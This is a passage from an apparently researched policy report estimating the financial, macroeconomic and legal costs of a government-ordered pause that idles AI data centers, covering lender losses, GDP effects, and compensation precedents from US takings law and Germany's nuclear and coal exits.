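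The risk can extend to an asset manager's clients. PIMCO bought about $18 billion of Hyperion's bonds, according to press reports in 2025, largely on behalf of its clients. Meta's guarantee makes these bonds much safer than a loan to a neocloud.

The largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to AI finance, but this includes ordinary loans to rich technology companies and to utilities. If 12 of the 36 idled reference campuses had borrowed as heavily as the one above, which is a guess, their lenders would be short $40 billion to $112 billion after two years. In its 2025 stress test, the Federal Reserve found that 22 large banks could lose about $550 billion and still meet their minimum capital requirements. On these figures, the shortfall alone wouldn't bring down the banking system, even if the banks bore all of it.

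The Federal Reserve's report calls the banking system sound and resilient, but Michael Barr, a Fed governor, has warned that complicated financing can make a selloff worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies could be exposed to just over $4 trillion of debt and other commitments, and says that joint ventures and circular financing hide who bears the risk. Circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products, also makes the real demand for AI hard to gauge, according to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026).

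In September and October, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed 23 market professionals, and 87 percent named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent of the 20 surveyed in the spring.

All these warnings are about AI earning less than investors hope, which would hurt weak companies first and give lenders some time to react. A pause would cut off revenue at hundreds of sites on the same day, so a fund that had spread its money across ten neoclouds would be no safer than one that had lent to a single company. But the machines would still work, and a credible restart date would give lenders a reason not to sell. The selloff Barr worries about therefore seems more serious than the direct losses, particularly if governments didn't say when the pause would end.

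### How lenders had tightened by autumn 2026

A pause would hit a credit market that has already become more selective. Several news reports said that AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Both figures reportedly come from Morgan Stanley, a bank that helps arrange this kind of borrowing. No company issued AI-related investment-grade bonds in the American market that month, although Amazon borrowed £4.25 billion in Britain and SoftBank sold about $10 billion of riskier bonds.

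Issuance did fall by Morgan Stanley's count, but the drop looks larger in comparison with June, the busiest month of the year. Issuance from January to September totaled $466 billion, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. The Federal Reserve, which uses a different definition, counted over $680 billion by October.

Morgan Stanley expected borrowing to pick up again before the end of the year. It attributed the slowdown to early borrowing, higher interest rates, and problems with permits, electricity and politics at new sites, not to a shortage of money. Ehsan (2026) reports in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* that by 27 October total corporate bond sales had passed a record set during the pandemic, though he also saw signs of strain. Baird-Remba (2026) reports in *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite* that investors were struggling to make room for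 so much AI debt, often at short notice.

Riskier projects had more trouble. In September, banks trying to sell on a loan of about $18 billion for Project Jupiter, an Oracle data center in New Mexico, were quoting only 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. The Taiwanese news report *AI債務市場急凍* (商傳媒, 2026) attributes the discount to construction delays, doubts about the site's electricity and Oracle's growing debts. The credit rating agency S&P had cut Oracle's rating in July to BBB−, one step above junk. Across the wider market, though, the extra interest investors demanded had risen only slightly on high-yield bonds by November and had hardly changed on safer ones.

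Lenders might charge more interest if they thought a pause was likely. A two-year pause would cost the reference campus's lenders about 8 percent of what they were owed in the slow case and 23 percent in the fast one. They would need roughly 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points of extra interest to cover a 5 percent chance of such a pause each year. On $35 billion of debt, that is between $140 million and $400 million a year, which Buterin's switch could cost chip owners even if nobody ever used it.

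### Standstills, extensions and guarantees

A payment standstill would be the cheapest help a government could give. It would stop lenders from demanding money or seizing chips until the pause ended. American governments have done this before. In 1933 Minnesota let courts delay foreclosures on homes and farms, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), partly because it was temporary and borrowers had to pay a reasonable rent. In 2020 Congress let people with federally backed mortgages postpone payments for up to 360 days.

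A family can live in its house during a standstill, but an idle campus earns no income to pay even a reduced rent. A standstill would therefore need to cover leases and guarantees as well as loans. Insurers would still have to pay their pensioners and banks repay their depositors, so central banks might have to lend to institutions that ran short of cash. If the standstill also stopped interest from building up, it would cost the reference campus's lenders $2.45 billion a year.

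Extending the loans afterwards would help some owners more than others. After two years with all payments postponed, the reference campus would need about $8.5 billion in its first year back to pay interest and start repaying the chip loan over five years. If the tenant returned at the old price, the campus would earn $11 billion and could make these payments without an extension. If the tenant had left and slow obsolescence had lowered rents, it would earn only about $7 billion, and less each year after that. Even eight years to repay probably wouldn't be enough, so the lenders would have to write off part of the debt. Extending customers' contracts by the length of the pause could therefore help more than extending the loans.

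A public guarantee would cover the remaining shortfall. A good precedent dates from September 2001, when the American government grounded every airliner after the terrorist attacks and Congress then offered airlines up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. Only six of the 16 airlines that applied received guarantees, worth about $1.6 billion in total. The government charged fees and took rights to buy the airlines' shares, and it made a profit even though some of the airlines later went bankrupt.

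Guarantees for AI campuses would be riskier, because the campuses would sit idle for a year or two and their equipment could become outdated, while the planes were flying again within days. For 12 heavily indebted campuses, covering every lender in full could cost up to $112 billion after two years. The government could reduce the bill by making lenders bear the first part of any loss. It should also exclude loans signed after the pause became likely, since lenders who expected a rescue would have little reason to be careful.

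## What would a pause cost the wider economy?

People other than chip owners and their lenders would also lose money. A 90 percent soft pause might leave American GDP, the value of everything the country produces, about 2 to 7 percent lower in the first year than it would otherwise have been, before any help from the central bank or the government. The range is wide because nobody seems to have published a sound estimate for idling data centers, so it combines separate evidence on three effects: companies would invest less in AI, people and firms would lose AI services, and shareholders would spend less as share prices fell.

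### Which pause causes which losses

| Measure | Investment | AI services | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new data centers | Construction stops, and chip purchases follow once existing halls are full | Continue, but soon can't grow much | Chipmakers fall, owners of running chips may gain |
| Cap on training | Falls, because developers need less computing power | Continue, but improve more slowly | Fall across the AI industry |
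| Halt in chip production | Chip purchases stop | Continue until the chips wear out | Chipmakers probably fall furthest |
| 90 percent soft pause | Mostly stops, since few companies would buy chips they can't run | 57 to 85 percent disappear | Fall across the AI industry, probably further than under a cap |

Under the first three measures, most of the early losses come from investment and share prices.

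### Investment in chips and buildings

A chart published by Parekh in October 2026 puts investment in the AI buildout at 3.6 percent of US GDP, or about $1.2 trillion a year with GDP at about $33 trillion. Railroad investment peaked at 2.2 percent of GDP, and investment in the internet and telecom boom at 1.1 percent. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a 2026 Bank of Italy paper by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, gives about 4 percent for 2025, but it counts all information-processing equipment and software, some of which has nothing to do with AI.

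Economists disagree about how much data center spending adds to growth, mainly because much of the equipment is imported. GDP covers only what a country produces itself, so statisticians add up all investment, including imported chips, and then subtract imports. A $30,000 chip from Taiwan adds $30,000 to American investment and $30,000 to the imports that are subtracted, so GDP doesn't change.

Technology investment's contribution to growth looks much larger when imports aren't subtracted. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the growth in American demand in the first half of 2025. After subtracting imports, Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment supplied only about a fifth of GDP growth over the first nine months of that year. For the first quarter, the subtraction reduced its contribution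 from over 1 percentage point to about 0.3. The investment firm PIMCO estimates that AI contributed about half a percentage point in the first half of 2025, and that it could have contributed a full point if the equipment had been made in the United States.

The imports mattered even more in the third quarter of 2026. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that AI imports subtracted about as much from growth as AI investment added. The Russian newspaper Kommersant cites an estimate that the imports subtracted 1.5 percentage points from growth of 4.3 percent. It adds that companies were buying early to avoid a tariff due in December, so the share of imports was probably higher than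 usual that quarter.

These growth figures can't be used directly to estimate the cost of a pause. Growth depends on how much investment rises from one year to the next, whereas a pause could remove all of it. If AI investment rose from 2.4 to 3.6 percent of GDP, for example, it would add 1.2 points to growth before imports, but stopping it would take away 3.6. The first-round loss is

loss = investment share × (1 − import share)

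PIMCO's estimates imply an import share of about 50 percent, and the Bank of Italy's figures for early 2025 imply about 70 percent. The reference campus also points to the higher number, since chips, servers and networks make up 70 percent of its cost. If all AI investment stopped, the United States would lose between

3.6% × (1 − 0.7) = 1.1% of GDP and 3.6% × (1 − 0.5) = 1.8% of GDP

or about $360 billion to $600 billion a year. The true loss could be somewhat larger. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may miss part of what American companies such as Nvidia earn from chips made abroad.

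The economist Menzie Chinn is less worried about this channel. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), he argues that an end to the boom would have little net effect on GDP if lost investment and lost imports have similar knock-on effects. He makes an exception for data centers and power stations, because American workers build those on site. A pause would therefore affect electricians and construction crews sooner than one would expect from the GDP figures.

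### The services people would lose

AI services count toward GDP either directly or through the products they help make. A sale counts directly when a consumer buys a ChatGPT subscription or a foreign company rents an American cluster. The computing power a developer uses to train a model also counts directly, and statisticians can record it as investment in research. When a carmaker buys ChatGPT subscriptions for its staff, they count only through the cars the company produces.

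Carpinelli and colleagues think that a large share of AI services still goes to final users, so losing them would soon lower GDP. They also expect new data centers to earn about as much in a year as they cost to build. They base this on cloud companies' advertised prices of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for a 72-chip rack that costs $4.5 million to install. Those prices are four to six times the reference campus's rent of $2.70 per chip per hour. At that rent, a year's revenue is about a quarter of the construction cost.

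If three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, American data centers are equivalent to 30 reference campuses, which together earn $360 billion a year. A 90 percent cut would remove $324 billion of that, or 1 percent of GDP. The cost to the economy is probably at least that much, since people rarely buy a service worth less to them than its price.

How much more it is worth is hard to tell. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them solve 15 percent more problems per hour on average, with the newest workers gaining the most. Gains across the economy look much smaller. Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed American workers in late 2024 and found that generative AI was saving about 1.4 percent of all working hours, which they thought could raise productivity by 1.1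 percent. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) still saw large gains on particular tasks but limited ones in national statistics, according to China Securities Journal's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026).

GDP also leaves out most of the benefit of free services. Only 5 percent of OpenAI's users paid for a subscription in late 2025, according to Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*. Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that generative AI was worth $97 billion to consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid for it.

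The surveys from 2024 are too old to show what AI is worth now, and the cost of losing it probably rises every year. A company that has used AI for six months can go back to its old methods because its staff still remember them. After five years, many of those people will have left, and their successors may never have done the work without AI. A 90 percent cut would return the world to the computing power of late 2024, but it would not bring back the staff and routines companies had then.

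Spending on AI is rising quickly too. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) assumes the industry's revenue will grow from $570 billion in 2026 to $1.52 trillion in 2028 without intervention. On that assumption, the same percentage cut would remove 2.7 times as much paid service in 2028 as in 2026.

### Falling share prices

AI companies make up an unusually large part of the stock market. According to Storm, Nvidia alone accounted for about 8.5 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in late 2025, and the seven biggest technology companies accounted for about 37 percent. *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) uses Federal Reserve data to show that the value of American households' shares rose by $10.71 trillion in the second quarter of 2026.

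Share prices can fall before any pause begins. On 20 November 2026, the S&P 500 closed more than 10 percent below its October record. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) attributes the fall partly to doubts about AI spending and partly to election victories by candidates who want to slow data-center construction.

People who lose wealth spend less, but economists disagree about how much less. Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, uses the conventional estimate that people cut their spending by about 3 cents a year for each dollar of share value they lose. He calculates that a 30 percent fall in share values would erase $24 trillion and cut annual spending by $720 billion, a bit more than 2 percent of GDP. Chinn cites a Banque de France estimate of 2.7 cents. Ma (2025) reports a figure of 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010.

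Furman thinks the effect has been only about 1 cent since the pandemic, because consumption hasn't risen much as a share of GDP despite enormous gains in share prices. Baker suggests that some of the extra spending may have gone into housing, which national accounts treat partly as saving, though he calls this speculative. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper, finds that the effect has grown stronger over time. It models falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500 and projects declines in consumption that are "sizable by historical standards".

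The table applies three of these estimates to Baker's figure of $80 trillion in shares. It may overstate the American loss, since foreigners own some of those shares.

| Fall in share prices | 1 cent per dollar | 2.7 cents | 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% of GDP | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 28% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 6.0% |

Baker thinks a 30 percent fall combined with a collapse in AI investment would almost certainly cause a recession. Chinn looked at a much smaller fall, of about $3 trillion, and concluded that it wouldn't be enough by itself to shrink the economy. He added that disorderly markets could make people more cautious and reduce spending further.

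### One investor's estimate

The 28 percent in the table is the only direct estimate of a pause's cost found for this question. It comes from a Bayesian Investor essay by an investor worried about his own portfolio. In its scenario, an international agency sharply limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 percent but existing services continue, so this is a cap on training, not a soft pause.

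| Group of companies | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developers | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Chipmakers | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Large cloud companies | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| S&P 500 companies outside AI | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Whole S&P 500 | 27.8% | 17.6% |

In the model, the S&P 500 falls by between 18.9 and 35.9 percent, depending on the assumptions about AI's economic importance and its dependence on training. The length of the pause makes little difference (the index falls by 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year pause), probably because the model also assumes that regulation will halve the rate of progress after the pause. Buterin's soft pause has no such permanent limit, so a believable promise to restart at full speed might make the fall smaller.

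The estimate is too fragile to rely on. It assumes that investors in 2028 would otherwise expect the economy to be growing 30 percent a year by 2040, which makes any delay to AI look extremely expensive. The model also implies that AI companies would lose $840 trillion, more than ten times the value it gives the entire S&P 500, so its figures are inconsistent. A reader of *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* on the forum LessWrong objected that the paper seems to confuse the stock market with the economy, since money that leaves AI goes into the next-best industry.

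### A rough range for the United States

Adding the three effects gives a very rough total for the first year.

| Loss as a share of US GDP | Cap on training | 90 percent soft pause |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.3% to 1.4% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Computing services | 0.4% to 0.8% | 1.0% to 2.9% |
| Shareholders' spending | 0.5% to 2.6% | 0.5% to 2.6% |
| Total | About 1% to 5% | About 2% to 7% |

The table's investment estimates assume that a quarter to three quarters of AI spending stops under a cap, and that half to all of it stops under a soft pause. They also assume that imports make up 70 percent of that spending in the low case and 50 percent in the high case.

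The estimates for services assume that a cap would cost the 30 American campuses between a third and 77 percent of their revenue, the same range as for the reference campus before new customers arrive, and that a soft pause would cost them 90 percent. The high estimate for a soft pause also assumes that the lost computing power was worth three times its rent to its users, which is a guess.

The low share-price estimate is based on a 19 percent fall in share prices and a 1-cent cut in consumer spending for each dollar of lost wealth. The high estimate uses a 36 percent fall and a 3-cent cut. A soft pause might do more damage than these estimates, because it would also stop the companies' current sales.

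The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3 percent in 2027. A 2 percent loss would cancel out most of that year's growth, while a 7 percent loss would cause a deeper recession than the one after the 2008 financial crisis, when output fell by about 4 percent. The totals leave out the drop in spending by people who lose their jobs, and any financial panic if borrowers default. They also leave out any steps people and companies would take to adapt.

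### What would soften the loss?

The AI boom uses workers and materials that other industries want. The economist Neil Dutta warned that data centers could make it harder to build houses (Ma 2025, *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding out’ effect*). By the third quarter of 2026, housing construction had fallen in six of the previous seven quarters (Baker 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). Investment in other kinds of buildings had been falling since early 2025, and businesses in several regions couldn't find construction workers.

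A pause would free some of those workers for other projects, along with electricity and money to lend. An electrician could move to a housing project within weeks if one were ready to start, but a specialist in liquid cooling might take much longer to find comparable work. If other projects replaced half of the lost domestic investment within a year, the high estimate for that part of a soft pause's cost would fall from 1.8 to 0.9 percent of GDP.

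Interest rates could fall too. Ten-year government bond yields have risen about 1 percentage point over the past year, and many economists blame AI borrowing for most of that rise, although Baker isn't sure they are right. The Federal Reserve also tends to cut its own rate when markets fall. NBER's *Why Does the Federal Reserve React to Market Downturns?* reports that since 1994 a 10 percent fall in share prices has predicted a cut of 0.32 percentage points. By that rule, a 28 percent fall would bring a cut of about 0.9 points.

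The Federal Reserve might have to be more careful about cutting rates this time, because inflation was high in 2026, mainly due to energy and food prices. A halt to AI investment would make cuts easier by lowering demand for power equipment, land and skilled labour. But losing AI services would make some work more expensive, and rate cuts can't replace services that companies depend on. Lower rates would therefore help more after a cap on training than after a soft pause.

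Governments could also spend more, for example by hiring idle construction crews to build power lines. But many have little room to borrow. China Securities Journal reports that the world's public debt may soon exceed its yearly GDP.

### Which countries would lose most?

Imports limit the damage a pause would do to American GDP, but the countries that supply them would lose exports. If imports make up 50 to 70 percent of American AI investment, that investment buys about $600 billion to $830 billion of foreign goods a year. Asian companies make most of the chips and much of the memory, and Carpinelli and colleagues found that finished servers came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

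Taiwan is probably the economy most exposed to a pause. Its factories make nearly all of Nvidia's accelerators, and its GDP is only around $1 trillion. If a pause cost it $100 billion of income from chips and servers, it would lose about a tenth of its GDP, a much larger share than the United States would in most cases. Taiwan's economy had also been growing fast. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the strongest economies combined close ties to the AI hardware industry with little exposure to expensive energy.

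South Korea makes much of the memory in AI servers, and semiconductors were about a quarter of its exports in 2025. Its stock market has already reacted to doubts about AI. The Kospi index fell more than 5 percent in one day during the November sell-off, and BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026) reports that the government prepared a fund to stabilize the market. South Korea would lose much less if somebody kept buying chips for use after the pause.

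China would lose investment and some exports. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that China and the United States together accounted for more than three quarters of net imports of AI hardware in 2025. According to China Securities Journal, the two countries have also built 57 percent of the world's new data centers since the start of 2024. But China has far less AI computing power than the United States, so it would probably lose fewer services.

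The IMF has also modelled a scenario in which AI investment pays off especially well. By 2029, GDP in that scenario is 0.7 percent higher in China and 0.6 percent higher worldwide than in the IMF's main forecast. If those gains were going to happen, a pause would delay some of them.

The United States would lose the most in dollars, because it has most of the AI clusters and much of the wealth held in AI shares. Poorer countries that neither make AI hardware nor own many AI shares would mainly lose access to AI services, though a recession in America would also hurt their exports.

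### Can the economy afford a pause?

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said in November 2025 that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. "We can't afford to go backwards," he added. The figures for a soft pause support his warning of a recession, but mainly because of lost services and falling share prices, which could easily cost more than the lost investment. If all AI investment stopped, the first-round loss would be less than 2 percent of GDP. Whether a pause would be worth a recession depends on what it would prevent, which these figures don't measure.

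Storm, an economist who calls the boom a bubble, thinks it will burst even without a pause. He thinks AI companies can't earn enough to pay for data centers costing more than $5 trillion, and that the chips will become obsolete within two or three years. He told Salon (2026) that a downturn would bring GDP closer to the economy most Americans already live in. He also accepted that if the rich lost money, other people could lose their jobs, especially in leisure industries.

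If Storm is right, a pause would bring forward some losses that were coming anyway. If there were even odds of a similar crash in the same two years without a pause, only about half of the expected fall in share prices would be a cost of the pause. But his argument looks weaker than it did in 2025 because rents for older chips have since risen, although the November sell-off shows that investors still have doubts.

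A crash would also leave the data centers running. After the dotcom bubble burst, other companies bought unused fibre-optic cable cheaply and used it. Customers could similarly keep using a bankrupt neocloud's chips, perhaps at lower prices. A soft pause would take away the services too, so even if a crash is coming, the pause would add between 1 and 3 percent of American GDP to the first year's losses.

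## Would governments have to compensate the owners?

The US government could probably order chips switched off for a year or two without compensating their owners, but it would probably have to pay if it took the chips away. Governments that close an industry sometimes pay more than the law clearly requires. Germany, for example, spent several billion euros on ending nuclear and coal power. Compensation would shift part of the cost of a pause from owners and lenders to taxpayers without reducing the total.

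### Taking property and restricting its use

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". If the government seizes or occupies property, it must pay, even if it has good reasons and soon gives the property back. If it only restricts what owners may do with their property, courts usually weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action, and owners often lose.

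The test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978). New York had declared Grand Central Terminal a landmark and refused to let its owner build a 50-story office tower on top. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a taking, partly because the owner could still run the station and earn a reasonable return from it.

Owners usually have to bring such claims against the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally can't block the government's action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023). A pause could therefore end years before the owners learned whether they would be paid.

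### Gold mines and coal mines

The closest American precedent is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping their miners and equipment would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. Owners could do only enough work to keep the mines safe and in repair, much like the upkeep an idle data center would need. Small mines were exempt. The order lasted almost 33 months, longer than Buterin's pause would last.

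The mine owners began suing in 1950, and the government estimated that losing could cost it $30 million to $60 million. In 1958, the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing because it had never occupied or used the mines and had acted reasonably in wartime.

The government had to pay in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951). It had seized most of the country's coal mines in May 1943 to prevent a strike, flown the American flag over them and made their managers its agents. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking, although it lasted less than six months. Pewee lost $36,128.96 during that time but received only $2,241.26, the part of the loss that the lower court attributed to government control. According to the main opinion, fair compensation for temporarily taking over a business is ordinarily the reasonable value of using it.

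Justice Harlan, dissenting in the gold case, thought the difference between closing the mines and taking them over was a technicality. If the government had taken them over and left them unused, he argued, it would have had to pay, even though the owners would have been no worse off than they were under the closure order. He also pointed out that no other wartime order had closed a lawful, productive industry. His argument would be stronger in a peacetime pause, because the majority had relied heavily on the sacrifices that war demands of everyone.

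### Building bans, union organizers and raisins

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe sought compensation for a 32-month ban on building, arguing that taking away all use of land, even temporarily, is automatically a taking. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three because land regains its value when a ban ends, but it said that a ban of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

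Chip owners have a better argument than the Tahoe landowners did that a temporary halt would hurt them. The average Tahoe buyer waited 25 years before building a house, so a 32-month ban on building made little difference. An AI chip may have a useful life of six years and earn half its money in the first two.

The rules are stricter when a government makes owners let people onto their property. California let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the visits were short and the farms stayed in business. The Court made an exception for most health and safety inspections, and said that a government may sometimes require access in exchange for a benefit such as a permit.

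Removing goods is riskier still for a government that doesn't want to pay. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a rule that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year, to support prices. The Court held that the government must pay for movable property it takes, just as it must for land. But it repeated an earlier warning that owners of such property should expect new regulations that might make it worthless. Chips are movable property, so both points apply to them.

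### Sealing, disabling or removing the chips

| Measure | Closest cases | Would the US government have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a licence, or ordering the owner to switch off | *Central Eureka*, *Tahoe-Sierra* | Probably not, for one or two years |
| Sealing racks, with occasional inspections | *Cedar Point* | Perhaps a small sum |
| Stationing inspectors on the campus | *Cedar Point* | Probably, at least for the access and space |
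| Taking over the campus | *Pewee Coal* | Yes, probably its rental value |
| Moving chips to government storage | *Horne*, *Pewee Coal* | Probably their rental value |
| Destroying working chips | *Horne* | Probably their market value |

Remote disabling carries the least legal risk, since nobody enters the building or touches the chips. Owners would still have a claim under *Penn Central*, and the result could depend on how a court measured their losses. *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011) suggests one method. Congress had temporarily kept landlords in a low-rent housing program, and one of them sued. The federal appeals court calculated the landlord's loss as 18 percent of the property's value over its whole life and found no taking. It knew of no case in which a court had found a taking for a loss of less than 50 percent.

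A two-year pause would cost the reference campus about $21 billion, or 42 percent of what it cost to build, if its chips kept becoming obsolete. If nobody installed better chips, the loss would be about $10 billion, or 20 percent. Both losses are below half, but a neocloud that rented its building could argue that it owned only the $35 billion of chips, in which case the larger loss would be 60 percent.

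The government would also argue that it was preventing a catastrophe, and courts allow more regulation for safety. That argument would be harder to make if the government stopped some owners from running approved models while others earned high rents from the same models. The law firm Vorys notes that takings claims against data center bans may be stronger when officials apply a ban selectively or keep extending it.

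Sealing is a closer case. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that requiring a landlord to allow even a small cable television box on a roof was a taking, but a state commission had set the usual payment at one dollar. Owners might get a similarly token amount for the space that seals occupy. The government could owe far more if a court treated a sealed rack as one the government had taken over. To reduce that risk, the law could require owners to lock their own breakers and let inspectors check the locks.

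The continuous physical access that Scher and colleagues propose would be harder to defend as an ordinary safety inspection, especially if the inspectors worked for a foreign government. Congress could require owners to allow access in order to get a licence to run chips, but *Horne* limits this method. The Court said in that case that growers did not have to give up their rights in order to sell raisins, because selling them was not a special benefit. Owners could argue the same about using their own computers.

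If the government removed the chips, it could owe far more than the owner had expected to earn. In *L. Vogelstein & Co., Inc. v. United States* (1923), the owner of copper taken by the government in wartime received the market price, even though the owner had paid more for the copper under long contracts. Compensation at the market price could benefit chip owners and their tenants when that price is high. The reference campus's contract brings in $12 billion a year, but at the late-November B200 price of $9.52 an hour, its chips could bring in up to $42 billion a year.

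### What Germany paid for its nuclear and coal exits

In 2002 Germany gave each nuclear plant a fixed amount of electricity that it could still generate before closing. A new government extended the plants' lives in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the same government ordered the oldest reactors to stop for three months, then passed a law requiring eight to close at once and the rest by 2022.

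The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of that law in December 2016. It held that the state hadn't expropriated the plants, because it hadn't acquired them. But two companies, RWE and Vattenfall, could no longer generate all the electricity they had been promised in 2002, and the court said they deserved a fair adjustment. Companies could also recover money they had invested in their plants because of the 2010 extension, but only if they had spent it before the policy changed in March 2011. Owners received nothing for the extra electricity that the extension would have let them sell. In 2020 the court rejected parliament's first compensation scheme, and the companies settled in 2021.

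| German scheme | Payment | How the government set it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear settlement, 2021 | €2.43 billion to four companies | Mostly €33.22 per megawatt-hour of electricity they could no longer generate |
| Lignite plants on standby, 2016–2023 | About €1.6 billion for 2.7 gigawatts | Lost earnings minus costs saved |
| Lignite exit, 2020 law | Up to €4.35 billion to RWE and LEAG | Negotiation, which the European Commission then reviewed |
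| First hard coal auction, 2020 | €317 million for 4.8 gigawatts | The lowest bids relative to the emissions saved |

Vattenfall received €1.425 billion of the nuclear settlement and RWE €880 million. Neither amount includes the full profits that the 2010 extension had promised.

The three-month shutdown in 2011 is closer to a pause. RWE challenged the shutdown order for its Biblis plant, and judges ruled the order unlawful. E.ON didn't challenge its order, and a Hanover court later rejected its claim for about €380 million partly for that reason. German chip owners would therefore probably sue on the first day of a pause to protect later claims for compensation.

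The lignite standby scheme is the closest precedent for paying owners to idle their data centers. Each power plant stayed ready to restart for four years and then closed permanently. The owners received about €150 million per gigawatt per year. The reference campus uses one gigawatt, and replacing its lost earnings would cost more than 60 times as much.

Auctions made Germany's hard coal exit cheaper. Owners bid the payment they would accept to close a plant, up to a limit that fell from €165,000 per megawatt in the first round to €89,000 in the last. The government could later close any remaining plants without paying their owners. The average winning bid in the first round was about €66,000 per megawatt. The winning bids included one for Vattenfall's Moorburg plant, which had cost about €3 billion and was only five years old.

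### Foreign investors

Investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim before an international tribunal instead of a local court. The Swedish company Vattenfall claimed about €4.7 billion from Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty while its case in the German courts continued. The 2021 settlement ended both cases. Germany may have settled partly because it couldn't be sure how the tribunal would rule.

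*S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000) is a good guide to how a tribunal might treat a temporary pause. Canada closed its border to exports of a toxic waste for about 16 months, which stopped an American company's business there. The tribunal held that this wasn't expropriation, because the closure only delayed an opportunity. But Canada had to pay the company about 6 million Canadian dollars because it had been protecting its own waste companies, which broke its promise to treat foreign investors equally. A pause that applied equally to domestically owned and foreign-owned chips would be much easier to defend.

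Advance notice also helps governments avoid paying compensation. In 2019 the Netherlands banned coal power from 2030. RWE and Uniper, the German owners of two new plants, began treaty claims and sued in a Dutch court. The court rejected their demands for compensation in 2022, partly because the companies had years to adapt and should have seen the change coming. Both later dropped their treaty claims. An emergency pause would give owners much less notice.

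American cloud companies could bring arbitration claims against South Korea or Singapore under US trade agreements, though both allow measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security. They couldn't bring such claims against Germany, Ireland or the Netherlands, because US treaties with those countries don't provide for investor arbitration. The simplest solution would be for countries joining a pause to agree that idling chips doesn't breach any investment treaty between them.

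### Owners in China

China's constitution requires the state to compensate owners when it expropriates or requisitions private property, and its Foreign Investment Law promises foreign companies fair and reasonable compensation. But owners have little practical protection against a national order to stop using their property, because Chinese courts can't strike down national laws. When the government banned Bitcoin mining and most for-profit school tutoring in 2021, it announced no general compensation for the owners. It has been more willing to help workers, and in 2016 it set up a 100-billion-yuan fund, mainly to resettle people who lost their jobs when it closed coal mines and steel mills. Many Chinese data centers belong to state-owned companies, which the government could support through state banks without calling it compensation.

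### Paying owners by the month

To keep idle campuses intact, a government could pay owners a monthly standby fee on the condition that they left the seals unbroken and maintained the equipment. The cost depends mainly on which losses the fee covers. The table assumes a cold campus with upkeep of $30 million a month and the same loans as before.

| Payment covers | Reference campus, per month | Reference campus, per year | 36 campuses, per year |
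|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | $30 million | $0.36 billion | $13 billion |
| Upkeep and loan interest | $234 million | $2.8 billion | $101 billion |
| Full loss in a one-year worldwide pause, if the chips keep their value | $363 million | $4.4 billion | $157 billion |
| Upkeep and all lost earnings | $947 million | $11.4 billion | $409 billion |

The last column shows the cost of cutting the world's stock by 90 percent. The interest figure is too high because not every owner has borrowed 70 percent of its costs. If 27 of the 36 campuses were in the United States, replacing all their lost earnings would cost about $307 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of American GDP. Covering only their upkeep and interest would cost $76 billion.

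Covering upkeep and interest looks like the best compromise for a pause of one or two years. It should prevent most bankruptcies and keep the equipment in good condition, while shareholders still bear much of the loss. Lenders would still need to agree to let owners repay their loans later.

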